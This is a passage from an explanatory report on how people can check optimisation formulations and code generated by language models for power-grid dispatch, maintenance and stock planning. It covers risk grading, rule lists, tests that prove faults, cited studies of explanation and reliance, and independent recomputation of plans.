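Safeguards can stop working, as one did before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which again involved no language model. The regional coordinator for the Midwest had software to estimate the state of the grid and test for failures. The US–Canada task force on the blackout found that this software did not work properly for most of that afternoon. It lacked the correct status of one line. An analyst fixed this but forgot to turn automatic operation back on, and then the status of a second line was wrong. The software was fully working again about two minutes before the final cascade, which left some 50 million people without power. Other causes included overgrown trees and a failed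 alarm system at an Ohio utility.

### Grading a use

The amount of checking should depend on whether people can undo the decision, how long they have before it takes effect, which independent safeguards come afterwards, and how much harm a wrong plan could do. The table applies these four criteria to three uses.

| | Stock query | Maintenance plan | Next-day generation schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
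| Example | What would it cost to stop using warehouse 2? | Which power lines should crews repair next month? | Which plants should run tomorrow? |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, since nothing has changed yet | Mostly, until the crews start work | Partly, but some plants take many hours to start |
| Time before it takes effect | Until someone acts on the answer | Weeks | Less than a day |
| Independent safeguards | The planner's judgement and the existing plan | The operator's study of planned outages | Reliability study, failure tests, adjustments on the day, relays |
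| Possible harm | Usually a limited amount of money | Local blackouts if the wrong lines are out together | Shortages across a region |
| Checking needed | Light | Moderate | Heavy |

Good safeguards do not always make up for the size of the possible harm. Suppose a stock order and a generation schedule each have a 2% chance of being wrong. A bad order costs $2,000, and staff catch half of the bad ones in time, so the average loss per order is 0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $20. A bad schedule could cost $5 million, and later safeguards stop 95% of the bad ones, but the average loss per schedule is still 0.02 × 0.05 × $5 million = $5,000. The real error rate for power problems is probably higher than 2%, and few organisations know what share of faults their safeguards would stop.

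If experts wrote and tested the underlying formulation, it is enough for the stock query to confirm that the change to the formulation matches the question and to have a specialist review a sample of answers. If the planner then wants to close the warehouse, the answer deserves a closer check because that decision is harder to undo, even though the software and the question are the same.

The maintenance plan's main advantage is that it leaves time for a proper review. A specialist should examine the formulation before anyone uses it, and engineers should check each plan with separate software before crews go out. The plan becomes more dangerous as the date approaches, because every line already out of service leaves fewer ways to correct a mistake.

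On present evidence, a grid operator should not let a language model write the formulation for a next-day generation schedule from scratch and then run it with only light checks. It is safer to keep the operator's tested formulation and have the language model make changes for which the request gives explicit numbers. The best models handled this type of request well in ProOPF, but an expert should still check every change. Similarly, for grid analysis, Wu and colleagues would allow spot checks of routine work once a site has validated the system, but want an expert to review each output that affects critical operations.

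The industry is a poor guide to the right grade, because errors in the same system can differ widely in the harm they cause. *Advancing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models for Demand Side Management* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes formulations and code for scheduling household electricity, including electric cars, for people with no training in optimisation. If the code omits the time by which a car must be ready, the owner may find it half charged in the morning and need other transport. But the paper's list of household equipment also includes medical devices, which the system is supposed to leave running at all times. Code that wrongly delayed one of these until electricity was cheaper, as it might a dishwasher, could put a life at risk.

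## Checking the formulation against the request

Before anyone runs a test, a person who knows the business but not the mathematics can compare the rules a plan must obey with everything in the formulation, both listed in plain words. In the dispatch example, this takes a few minutes and reveals the missing line limit.

### Writing down the rules first

The planner should list the rules before looking at the plan or the formulation. Virk and Liu found that omissions are easy to overlook, but with a list, the planner can find missing constraints by looking for rules that have no matching constraint in the formulation.

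Old schedules can help the planner remember rules that everyone takes for granted. For example, plant B ran last night, even though plant A is much cheaper, because the line could not carry any more power from plant A. When a past plan looks more expensive than necessary, either someone planned badly or a rule prevented a cheaper plan. Incident reports and plans that operators refused to carry out are also good places to look for these rules.

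For the dispatch example, the planner might write:

1. The city gets the 100 MW it needs.
2. Plant A produces no more than 100 MW.
3. Plant B produces no more than 60 MW.
4. The line from plant A carries no more than 70 MW.
5. Of the plans that obey these rules, we want the cheapest.

Rules in the request should include numbers wherever possible. A formulation that sets the limit at 140 MW by adding the ratings of two circuits would seem to match "Don't overload the line", but it would conflict with "No more than 70 MW".

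### Listing what the formulation contains

Suppose the planner's request to the language model had four sentences:

1. The city needs 100 MW for the next hour.
2. Plant A can produce up to 100 MW and costs $20 per MWh.
3. Plant B can produce up to 60 MW and costs $50 per MWh.
4. Find the cheapest way to supply the city.

The planner now asks the system to list every variable, constraint, number, unit and assumption in the formulation, along with the objective, and to give the sentence that each item came from. An accurate list would look like this:

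| Item | Type | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Output of plant A, in MW | Variable | 2 |
| Output of plant B, in MW | Variable | 3 |
| Lowest total of $20 per MWh from A and $50 per MWh from B | Objective | 2, 3, 4 |
| The two outputs add up to 100 MW | Constraint | 1 |
| Plant A produces between 0 and 100 MW | Constraint | 2 |
| Plant B produces between 0 and 60 MW | Constraint | 3 |
| All the power that leaves a plant reaches the city | Assumption | None |

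The planner checks their rules one at a time and finds a matching item in the list for rules 1, 2, 3 and 5. Rule 4 has none, because the request never mentioned the line. The planner adds a sentence about the line to the request, and the system writes a new formulation and a new list. The planner should compare the whole list again, because the language model may have changed something else while adding the limit.

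The planner then looks for a rule or fact to support each item, but finds none for the last. If the line loses 3% of the power it carries, 70 MW from plant A delivers only 67.9 MW, and the city is 2.1 MW short. The planner may still decide deliberately that such a loss is too small to matter.

Checking in this direction also catches invented numbers, such as a price for plant B, and restrictions that nobody asked for, because both would appear in the list without a source.

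Units need a separate check. An equipment file might give the line's rating as 70,000 kW, which is 70 MW. If the code reads this as 70,000 MW, the line limit in the formulation never restricts anything. A planner who sees "70,000 MW" in the list should notice the error, since no power line carries that much.

A rule stated in plain words can still be ambiguous, for example about whether a machine's five repair days must be consecutive. For any rule about timing or sequence, the planner can ask for one plan that the constraint allows and a similar one that it forbids.

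Comparing the lists can't reveal a rule missing from both, so the planner should also ask about gaps. A general question such as "Is anything missing?" may produce only general caveats. A specific question such as "How does the power get from plant A to the city?" is better because no item in the list answers it.

Follow-up questions may not help much on their own, though. In a preliminary study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The planner has an advantage over these participants, because the relevant fact may be in the planner's own files.

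### Tools for the comparison

Gurobi's *A deeper look*, a guide to building optimisation models with chatbots, recommends a similar step. The language model restates the request as objectives and constraints, and the user checks whether the restatement leaves out any of their assumptions. The guide also recommends having the language model write the mathematics, even for users who can't read it, because in Gurobi's experience this leads to better code. These recommendations are practical advice, not findings from a user study.

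Software can do some of the clerical work. If a program numbers the sentences of a request and requires every item to cite one, it can flag items without a source and sentences that no item cites. It would flag the assumption about lost power but not the missing line limit, because no sentence in the request mentions the line and the rule appears only in the planner's own list.

The chatbot for diagnosing infeasible formulations can also make a similar table from working code, as *OptiChat* describes. It sorts the formulation into sets, known data, variables, constraints and objectives, and describes each in plain language. It then writes an introduction for people who know the business but not optimisation. This took less than a minute for each of 24 test formulations, while optimisation experts most often reported taking 18 to 40 minutes to write a description of a working formulation.

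Users can then ask questions. The table below shows the share of 172 test questions that the chatbot answered correctly using OpenAI's o3, which is now an old model but was the best of the four tested.

| Type of question | Example for the dispatch problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | What is the capacity of plant B? | 97.4% |
| Sensitivity | How much does the cost depend on demand? | 94.4% |
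| Diagnosis | What must change to make a plan possible? | 89.7% |
| What if | What if demand rises by 10 MW? | 87.2% |
| Why not | Why not take 80 MW from plant A? | 78.4% |

About two thirds of o3's errors were logic errors, in which the chatbot examined the wrong part of the formulation or a different alternative from the one the user meant. A user could easily miss such an error because the answer would still look reasonable.

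Optimisation experts, not practitioners, judged the chatbot's descriptions for accuracy, coverage and clarity, so the study does not show whether a grid planner would understand them or find a fault by reading them. The test formulations also came from experts, so the chatbot was explaining sound models rather than generated ones that might be wrong.

Venkatachalam (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization*, describes a stock-planning tool that adapts its summaries to the reader. Analysts see individual items, managers see product families, and executives see regions. These summaries help people read a plan, but an executive's summary may leave out every constraint the executive would need to check.

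### Asking why not

People often question a plan by suggesting another one. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the solver chose its plan over the other, and a language model can easily make one up. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, give an example from a program that plans university degrees. They asked a language model why a programming course was not in the third semester. The model replied that putting it there would break the prerequisite rules, but a plan with the course in that semester was allowed and just as good.

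The tool LLMxMIP makes the solver find the reasons before the language model writes anything. It turns the question into a constraint that forces the user's alternative, and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the original. If a plan can meet all these conditions, the alternative is equally good. If none can, the solver finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The tool links the constraints that share variables, describes each in a template sentence, and gives the result to a language model to turn into a paragraph.

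In the dispatch example, the planner could ask, "Why not take 80 MW from plant A?" If the formulation is correct, the explanation should mention the line, because 80 MW exceeds its 70 MW limit. If the formulation omits that limit, it allows 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B, but this costs $2,600 an hour, compared with $2,000 for taking everything from A. The explanation would then be that plant B is more expensive, which a planner who knows about the line will recognise as the wrong reason. Questions about plans that a rule should forbid are therefore especially useful, and a solver can turn them into systematic tests.

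Lera-Leri and colleagues compared explanations written with and without the links between constraints. For degree plans, the explanations mentioned 84% of the relevant reasons with the links and 64% without them. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. These automatic measures do not show whether anyone understood the explanations, and a study with users is still to come. By a standard readability formula, the degree-plan explanations require about 21 years of formal education, more than most students have. An expert also has to write the templates, and a template that misdescribes a constraint would make every explanation that uses it wrong.

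### When the description does not match the code

All of these checks depend on the description accurately reflecting the code that runs. A language model that writes the formulation, the code and the list in one conversation may describe the intended code instead of the code it wrote. Suppose it mistakenly codes the missing limit as 700 MW but lists it as 70 MW. Every rule in the request then has a match in the list, but the solver's answer still puts 100 MW on the line.

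Asking the model to show its reasoning does not solve this. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that the reasoning text a model displays does not faithfully represent how it computed its answer.

It is safer to generate the list from the finished code, in a new conversation that does not include the request. A model that has not been given the figure of 70 MW is less likely to report it when the code contains 700. A comment or a variable name could still mislead the model, so it helps to remove the comments first. Gurobi can also export the formulation it received to a text file that lists the constraints and their numbers. For two power plants, a patient planner could check this file directly. For a large grid, the file might have many thousands of lines, and the planner would need a program to count the constraints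 of each kind, or a formal proof that the code matches the mathematics.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even an accurate explanation could do harm if it persuades people to stop checking. Kim and colleagues tested this in their main experiment. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system. Half of the system's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

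| What came with the AI's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. They helped more when the answer was right than they hurt when it was wrong, so they would raise the average score of anyone using a fairly reliable system. But as in the cockpit study, the average doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is.

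Sources helped in both cases, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, though people who click on links may also be more careful in general. For a generated formulation, this suggests printing the sentence from the request beside each constraint, so the planner doesn't have to click to see it.

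Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations that put the share at about half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when they saw one of these, compared with 16.7% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The contradictions evidently helped some people, but most still accepted the wrong answer.

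*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a more realistic setting. In its field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not. Some worked without AI, some received an AI recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale.

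Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than bare recommendations. In the 2025 paper, recommendations led to better decisions than no AI, with or without rationales. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites a later version of the work, in which only the bare recommendations did. However, judging which inventions deserve support is partly a matter of opinion, unlike checking whether a formulation includes a line limit.

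SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a similar result. In studies by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right. In a revised version of their paper, however, the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers concluded that no single kind works for every task.

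The most useful comparison here is by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency, because their participants, like the planner, had to check statements against a text. The 162 participants judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the reported averages.

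| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% |

The explanations saved the most time, but people who read them accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who read the three paragraphs saved less time but caught about four wrong answers in five. Only the paragraphs gave people the evidence they needed to check the answer.

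The comparison put explanations at some disadvantage, because the researchers had instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. But a system is in a similar position when a planner asks it to explain a formulation it has just written. A list of constraints, each with the matching sentences from the request, is closer to the three paragraphs, so the planner should ask for that instead of an argument that the formulation is correct.

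Short extracts have limits too. When answers combined information from several places, the group with the full article did best, although its lead over the group with the paragraphs was not statistically significant. A rule such as "keep enough in reserve to replace the largest plant" may depend on three sections of an operating manual, in which case one quoted sentence is not enough to check it.

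Explanations may be more useful to people who can judge them. The health news site DHInsights describes a study in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy but did bring their confidence closer to it. A grid engineer can similarly judge the statement "the line carries at most 70 MW", but not the statement that a variable for switching plant B on may take any value between 0 and 1. If the planner can't say what an item would mean for the power plants, they should mark it for a specialist instead of accepting the system's explanation.

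## Testing the model and its answer

A planner who can't judge an item in the formulation can still run the code with different numbers and see how the answer changes. For example, the planner can check whether the plan becomes more expensive when the line from plant A can carry more power, or whether the cost is zero when the city needs no power. The planner can work out what should happen in both cases without knowing the correct plan, and if the code gives an impossible answer, it contains a fault.

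In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Haifeng Li and Mo Hai compare this kind of testing to the way an operations researcher questions a junior colleague's model. A computer can run dozens of these tests in under a second. But some kinds of test miss many faults, and others report faults in correct code.

### Pushing a number to an extreme

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes optimisation code, tests it and tries to repair it. A language model first lists constraints and costs that the request calls for. For each one, ReLoop drastically changes the number behind it, such as by multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and solves the problem again. If the optimal value moves by less than 5%, ReLoop treats this as a sign that the code may ignore the number, and prompts the language model to repair it. If the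 value moves by more than 30%, or the problem becomes infeasible, ReLoop treats the constraint or cost as present. It records changes between 5% and 30% but does not act on them.

In the dispatch example with a demand of 100 MW, this test cuts the line limit from 70 MW to 0.07 MW. The correct formulation becomes infeasible, because plant B can supply only 60 MW. The code without the line limit still gives a cost of $2,000 an hour, so ReLoop issues a warning.

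The test raises a false alarm when the plan doesn't need the resource that the number limits. At a demand of 60 MW, plant A supplies the whole city. Cutting plant B's capacity from 60 MW to 0.06 MW therefore leaves the cost at $1,200 an hour, and ReLoop would warn that the capacity limit is missing even though the code contains it.

False alarms do more harm when software acts on them, because a language model may damage correct code while trying to fix it. ReLoop therefore undoes any repair that changes the best value by more than 4%. In the dispatch example, this safeguard would also undo the right repair, since adding the line limit raises the cost by 45%, from $2,000 to $2,900. The warning would be more useful for a person to review than for software to act on automatically.

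Lian and colleagues tested ReLoop on 190 stock-planning problems from retail, most of which combine several rules, such as those on storage space, shelf life and delivery times. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

| Version | Code ran and returned a plan | Correct | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for code | 72.1% | 22.6% | 49.5% |
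| With a four-step prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 62.6% |
| With repair of crashes as well | 99.5% | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| With extreme-value tests as well | 100.0% | 31.1% | 68.9% |

The whole system raised the share of code that ran from 72.1% to 100%, but the share of correct code only from 22.6% to 31.1%. The gain in correct code came entirely from the four-step prompt, which made the language model write out the mathematics before the code and check the result against the request. The repairs removed the remaining crashes but produced no net gain in correct answers, so the share of problems where the code ran but gave a wrong answer rose from about half to more than two thirds.

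About 69% of the programs that ran were wrong, both at the start and at the end. A program that ran was therefore no more likely to be correct at the end, but users would have seen more programs run and none crash, the situation that worried the NED-Tree team.

The extreme-value tests were more useful on 203 simpler problems from an existing benchmark, where they raised Claude's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%. They led to 11 corrected answers and two spoiled ones. Lian and colleagues explain that many errors in these problems were a single missing constraint or cost. In the retail problems, the language model had more often got the structure of the whole problem wrong, and its code still reacted plausibly when the numbers changed. They acknowledge that the language model that writes the code also chooses which constraints to test, so it may omit the same rule from both the code and the tests.

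### Tests that prove a fault

In July 2026, Li and Hai replaced these thresholds with tests that a correct formulation always passes. They assign each number in the request a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and use optimisation theory to work out how the best value may respond when the number changes. For example, raising a capacity only loosens a constraint, so if the minimum cost rises, the code is not using that number as a capacity. This proves the code wrong without a reference answer, but only if the number's role was assigned correctly.

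| Test | Change in the dispatch example | What a correct formulation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise the line limit from 70 to 80 MW | The cost must not rise (it falls from $2,900 to $2,600) |
| Curvature | Solve for demands of 60, 80 and 100 MW | The middle cost must not exceed the average of the other two ($1,900 against $2,050) |
| Zero capacity | Set the line limit to 0 at a demand of 100 MW | No plan is possible |
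| Zero demand | Set the demand to 0 | The cost is exactly $0 |
| Prohibitive cost | At a demand of 60 MW, raise plant A's price to $1 million per MWh | The cost is the same as without plant A ($3,000) |
| Exchange | Swap all the data of two interchangeable plants | The cost stays the same |

The curvature test works because a solver uses the cheapest power first, so each extra megawatt costs at least as much as the one before. This pattern can fail when plants switch on and off, so Li and Hai run the test on a version of the model that lets whole-number variables take fractional values. The prohibitive-cost test finds costs that the code leaves out. If the objective omitted plant A's price, the solver would keep taking 60 MW from A and report a cost of $0 instead of $3,000.

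A direction test can't detect the missing line limit, because the faulty code returns $2,000 whatever the limit is, and the rule allows the cost to stay the same. The zero-capacity test detects it by setting the line limit to 0. Plant B's 60 MW can't meet the demand of 100 MW, so the problem is infeasible. The faulty code still reports an optimal plan at $2,000 an hour, which proves that it ignores the limit.

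Someone has to know in advance that the change should make the problem infeasible. Li and Hai work this out by making the same change to a declared structure, which is a trusted statement of the variables, objective and constraints, and solving it. Without a declared structure, the planner has only the generated formulation, and if that lacks the line limit, it gives no reason to expect that closing the line would matter. In the dispatch example, the planner can use their own list of rules instead, because simple arithmetic shows that the city would be 40 MW short. For a large grid, the declared structure would have to be a formulation that a specialist has already checked, such as last year's.

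### Errors that these tests can't see

Suppose the formulation includes the line limit, but someone entered it incorrectly as 700 MW. The zero-capacity test replaces 700 with 0, the problem becomes infeasible as it should, and the code passes. The test shows that the code has a line limit, but not that the limit has the right value.

A mistake in units can also pass every test that changes one number at a time. If the code reads plant B's price as a tenth of its true value, raising the price still raises the cost or leaves it the same, and a prohibitive price still keeps plant B from being used. The exchange test can expose this error, but it requires both plants to have the same kinds of data, and in the original example only plant A depends on a line. Suppose plant B also has its own line, rated at 65 MW. With the faulty code, the cost at 100 MW is $1,100 an hour before the two plants'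 data are swapped and $1,640 after. In a correct formulation, it is $2,900 both times.

Two other changes pass the whole set of tests. One is multiplying every cost by the same factor, for instance by counting in cents, which doesn't change the best plan. The other is adding an unnecessary constraint that never binds for any of the tested numbers, which is harmless until conditions move outside the tested range.

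### How often the tests catch errors

Li and Hai started with 326 correct formulations of published word problems and made 6,947 versions, each with one deliberate error. Their tests flagged none of the correct formulations, while their reimplementation of ReLoop's 5% rule flagged 54.9% of them, mostly because of limits that did not affect the plan.

*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different false-alarm rate for ReLoop. The study collected pairs of written formulations and code from language models, and used formal proofs to determine which pairs matched. ReLoop flagged only 0.4% of the matching pairs, but it also flagged only 9.5% of the pairs that did not match. The two studies measure different things, because code can match a written formulation that is wrong, and Li and Hai tested the 5% rule without the rest of ReLoop, so the false-alarm rate in practice is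 uncertain.

The next table shows how many deliberate errors Li and Hai's tests caught, with and without a declared structure.

| Error | With declared structure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Constraint in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Cost or profit missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% |
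| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |

Li and Hai call the errors in the first five rows core errors. Together, the tests caught 56.1% of them with a declared structure. Without one, they caught about 29%, calculated from the same data.

The tests caught every missing constraint for which the declared structure guaranteed that a zero capacity or an enormous requirement would make the problem infeasible. This guarantee existed for only 270 of the 846 omissions, because in many business problems a company with none of some resource can make less and still have a feasible plan. Without a declared structure, the tests caught none of the omissions, even though this is the fault that makes a plan look cheap.

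Li and Hai also work through a problem in which a bakery chain chooses which of three depots to open. The best plan costs $2,760 a week. When they deleted the rule that the Brook depot can ship only if it is open, the cost fell to $2,150 and none of the tests detected the error. The $610 difference is exactly the weekly cost of running Brook, so the faulty plan appears to ship bread from Brook without opening it. A manager who read the plan with this rule in mind could notice the error.

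The tests are guaranteed to raise no false alarms only if every number has the right role. In everyday use, a language model would usually assign the roles. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B did this, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated formulations whose values matched the reference. Li and Hai found that 119 of these 155 were sound. In those cases the language model had mislabelled a number, for instance by treating an amount per unit as a total requirement. When a test was skipped if the label conflicted with the way the code used the number, the flags fell from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong answers caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%. A planner could avoid some of these false alarms by assigning the roles personally, since recognising 70 MW as a limit and $50 as a price takes no mathematics.

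### Plans that must be possible or impossible

The planner can also test the code's constraints by giving it a complete plan. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint injection. The method removes the objective, adds constraints that force a particular plan, and runs the solver to check whether that plan is feasible. Correct code accepts a permitted plan and rejects one that breaks a rule.

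In the dispatch example, the planner can fix plant A's output at 100 MW and plant B's at zero. This plan meets the demand and respects both plants' capacities, so only the line limit can rule it out. Correct code reports the problem as infeasible. Code without the limit accepts the plan, and so does the code with a limit of 700 MW, even though that code passed the zero-capacity test. The planner can then fix A's output at 70 MW and B's at 30 MW. If the code rejects this plan, it contains a restriction that nobody asked for.

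A forbidden plan should break only one rule. Plant A can't produce 120 MW, so if the planner forced that output at a demand of 120 MW, even code without a line limit would reject the plan, and the test wouldn't reveal the missing limit.

Luo and colleagues developed the method for delivery routes. In one of their examples, a van drives in a loop between three customers and never visits the depot. Code that lacked the rule against such loops still gave the correct best distance, but it accepted the impossible route when the researchers forced that route. They also used these tests to train a small model to write routing code. It got 93.0% of their 700 test problems right, compared with 89.0% when trained on matching values alone. This suggests that the tests provide information that matching values do not, but it does not show how many faults they would catch for a user.

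Experts had to write the templates for the routing problems and the methods for breaking each rule. A planner can supply a few forbidden plans from experience. These tests can't find faults that arise only when several rules interact, unless someone thinks of a plan that exposes them.

### Testing the tests

Tests may pass because the code is right or because the tests are too weak to find anything wrong. Software engineers check for weak tests with mutation testing, in which they deliberately put a small error in the code and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests cannot detect that error.

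Suppose the planner tests the dispatch code only at a demand of 60 MW and then changes the line limit from 70 to 60 MW. The cost is still $1,200 an hour, so the tests miss the change. The planner should add tests just below and just above the point where each limit starts to matter:

| Demand | Correct result | Without the line limit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| 71 MW | $1,450 | $1,420 |
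| 130 MW | $4,400 | $3,500 |
| 131 MW | infeasible | $3,550 |

For a real grid, someone could build a small version with two or three plants and run the same code on it. The planner can work out the correct results for the small version by hand and compare them with the code's results. This only works if the code reads its data from a separate source instead of containing the numbers for one particular day.

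In *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025) of IBM Research used language model agents to test formulations of about 100 textbook problems. One agent wrote tests from the problem description, another wrote a formulation to try them on, and a third introduced an error into that formulation. With OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, the tests caught 76% of the deliberate errors. They caught 69% when the weaker GPT-4o wrote the formulations.

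Zadorojniy and colleagues then ran the tests on nine formulations from outside the process, chosen because their answers differed from the published ones. Both faulty formulations failed the tests, but so did two of the seven correct ones. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a language model can write wrong tests as well as wrong constraints, so when a test fails, someone should check both the test and the code.

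They also show mathematically that the choice of test data matters, because tests that only check the best plan are only guaranteed to detect errors in binding constraints. At a demand of 100 MW, the line limit is binding but plant B's capacity is not. At 130 MW, both are. Plant A's capacity of 100 MW never binds because the line limits its output first, so an error in that capacity could stay hidden for years, until the line is upgraded.

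### Models that interact with other models

Some generated formulations must work with another organisation's software. For instance, a supplier and a retailer may agree on deliveries without revealing their costs. Each side's program produces a plan, and a coordinating program adjusts prices until the plans match. A faulty formulation can produce a sensible plan when run alone but respond wrongly to the prices.

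Suppose plant B's owner uses generated code to decide how much power to offer at each price. B's power costs $50 per MWh to produce, so the owner should offer all 60 MW at a price of $60 and nothing at $40. If the code leaves out the production cost, it will offer 60 MW at both prices. A test at $60 alone would miss the error, because the code's answer at that price is correct.

*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) tests generated code by running it briefly against a trusted program that represents the other side. The system checks, for example, whether offers move in the right direction when prices change, whether the two sides approach agreement, and whether any cost in the data is missing from the code. It then repairs the code or rewrites the formulation. The table shows how often the code reproduced the intended costs in 40 invented supply-chain scenarios, averaged over five runs.

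| Version | Matched the intended costs |
|---|---|
| Generated code alone | 45.0% |
| With checks on the code by itself | 66.0% |
| With checks against the trusted program | 80.0% |
| With lessons from earlier scenarios as well | 93.0% |

Inspecting the code and observing its behaviour exposed different errors. Checks on the code by itself left 13 scenarios wrong. Inspection alone fixed four of these, observation alone fixed five, and both together fixed eight. The full system's remaining failures mostly came from unusual cost structures, such as overtime rates, from ambiguous requests, and from combinations of many rules. A short run may never reach the production level at which overtime starts.

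Xu and colleagues, who work at Amazon, used the same trusted program in all scenarios. They present the method as a check before deployment. Somebody must first write and verify the trusted program, so the method is more practical for a large company taking on many new partners than for two small firms.

### Recomputing the plan independently

It is usually much easier to check a plan than to find the best one. A short program that doesn't use the generated formulation can take the plan, compare it with the original data and recalculate the cost. For the plan from the code without the line limit, it might look like this:

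```python
a, b = 100, 0                     # the plan to check, in MW
print("demand met:", a + b == 100)
print("plant A:", 0 <= a <= 100)
print("plant B:", 0 <= b <= 60)
print("line:", a <= 70)           # rating from the engineers' records
print("cost:", 20*a + 50*b)
```

The line check prints "False" because the plan puts 100 MW on a 70 MW line. It prints the same result whether the formulation omits the limit or mistakenly sets it to 700 MW, provided the check takes the line's rating from the engineers' records and not from the formulation's data file.

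Recalculating the cost catches other errors, such as the invented price of $15 for plant B, which made a plan costing $3,800 an hour appear to cost $1,700. A large gap between the reported and recalculated costs shows that the objective or its data are wrong, even if the plan breaks no rule.

The checks complement each other. The table shows which of them would expose four different faults at a demand of 100 MW.

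| Fault | Zero line limit | Permitted and forbidden plans | Recomputed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Line limit of 700 MW | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Plant B's price is $15 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Needless rule that plant B must produce at least 40 MW | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Recomputing the plan misses the needless rule because the plan is acceptable, though it costs $300 an hour more than necessary. The check also covers only the plan it is run on. At a demand of 60 MW, the faulty code produces a correct plan, which passes, but the fault remains in the code and could affect the plan for the next cold evening. An organisation that relies on this check therefore has to run it on every plan.

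Checking a plan for a power grid takes more than comparing each plant's output with a list of limits. Operators cannot simply choose which line the power takes, because it divides among the available routes according to their electrical properties. A power-flow calculation uses the planned output and demand at each point to work out how much power each line would carry.

Suppose two routes connect plant A to the city, one rated at 40 MW and the other at 30 MW. A formulation might add the ratings and allow 70 MW. But if the 30 MW route has twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the other, it carries half as much power. Of 70 MW, about 47 MW would then take the 40 MW route and overload it. Plant A can safely send only 60 MW, and the best plan costs $3,200 an hour instead of $2,900. Checking the plan against the 70 MW total would miss the overload, but a power-flow calculation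 would show it. Engineers can repeat the calculation with each line out of service in turn to see whether the plan would still work after a single failure.

Other fields can run similar checks. A stock manager can test a proposed ordering plan against last year's sales and count how often stock would have run out. A bus operator can drive a few of the proposed routes. In the Louisville case, a trial with children at the actual stops might have exposed the unrealistic timings before the whole district depended on them.

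### What a clean pass is worth

If a formulation passes its tests, the chance that it is faulty falls, but often by less than people expect. Suppose that 10% of generated formulations are faulty, and that the tests raise no false alarms and catch 56% of faults, roughly the rate for core errors with a declared structure. Of 1,000 formulations, 100 are faulty. The tests catch 56 of these and pass the other 44, along with all 900 correct ones. A formulation that passes therefore has a 44 in 944 chance of being faulty, or about 4.7%.

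In general, the remaining risk is:

```
remaining risk = e × (1 − d) / (1 − e × d)

e = share of formulations that are faulty before testing
d = share of faulty formulations that the tests catch
```

The numerator is the share of formulations that are faulty and pass the tests, and the denominator is the share that pass. To reduce a 10% risk to 1%, the tests would have to catch about 91% of the faults.

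False alarms cause the tests to reject some correct formulations. The table compares three sets of tests on 1,000 formulations, using Li and Hai's rates for core errors. The percentages come from unrounded figures.

| | Li and Hai's tests, with declared structure | Li and Hai's tests, without | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, rejected | 56 | 29 | 74 |
| Correct, rejected | 0 | 0 | 494 |
| Faulty, passed | 44 | 71 | 26 |
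| Correct, passed | 900 | 900 | 406 |
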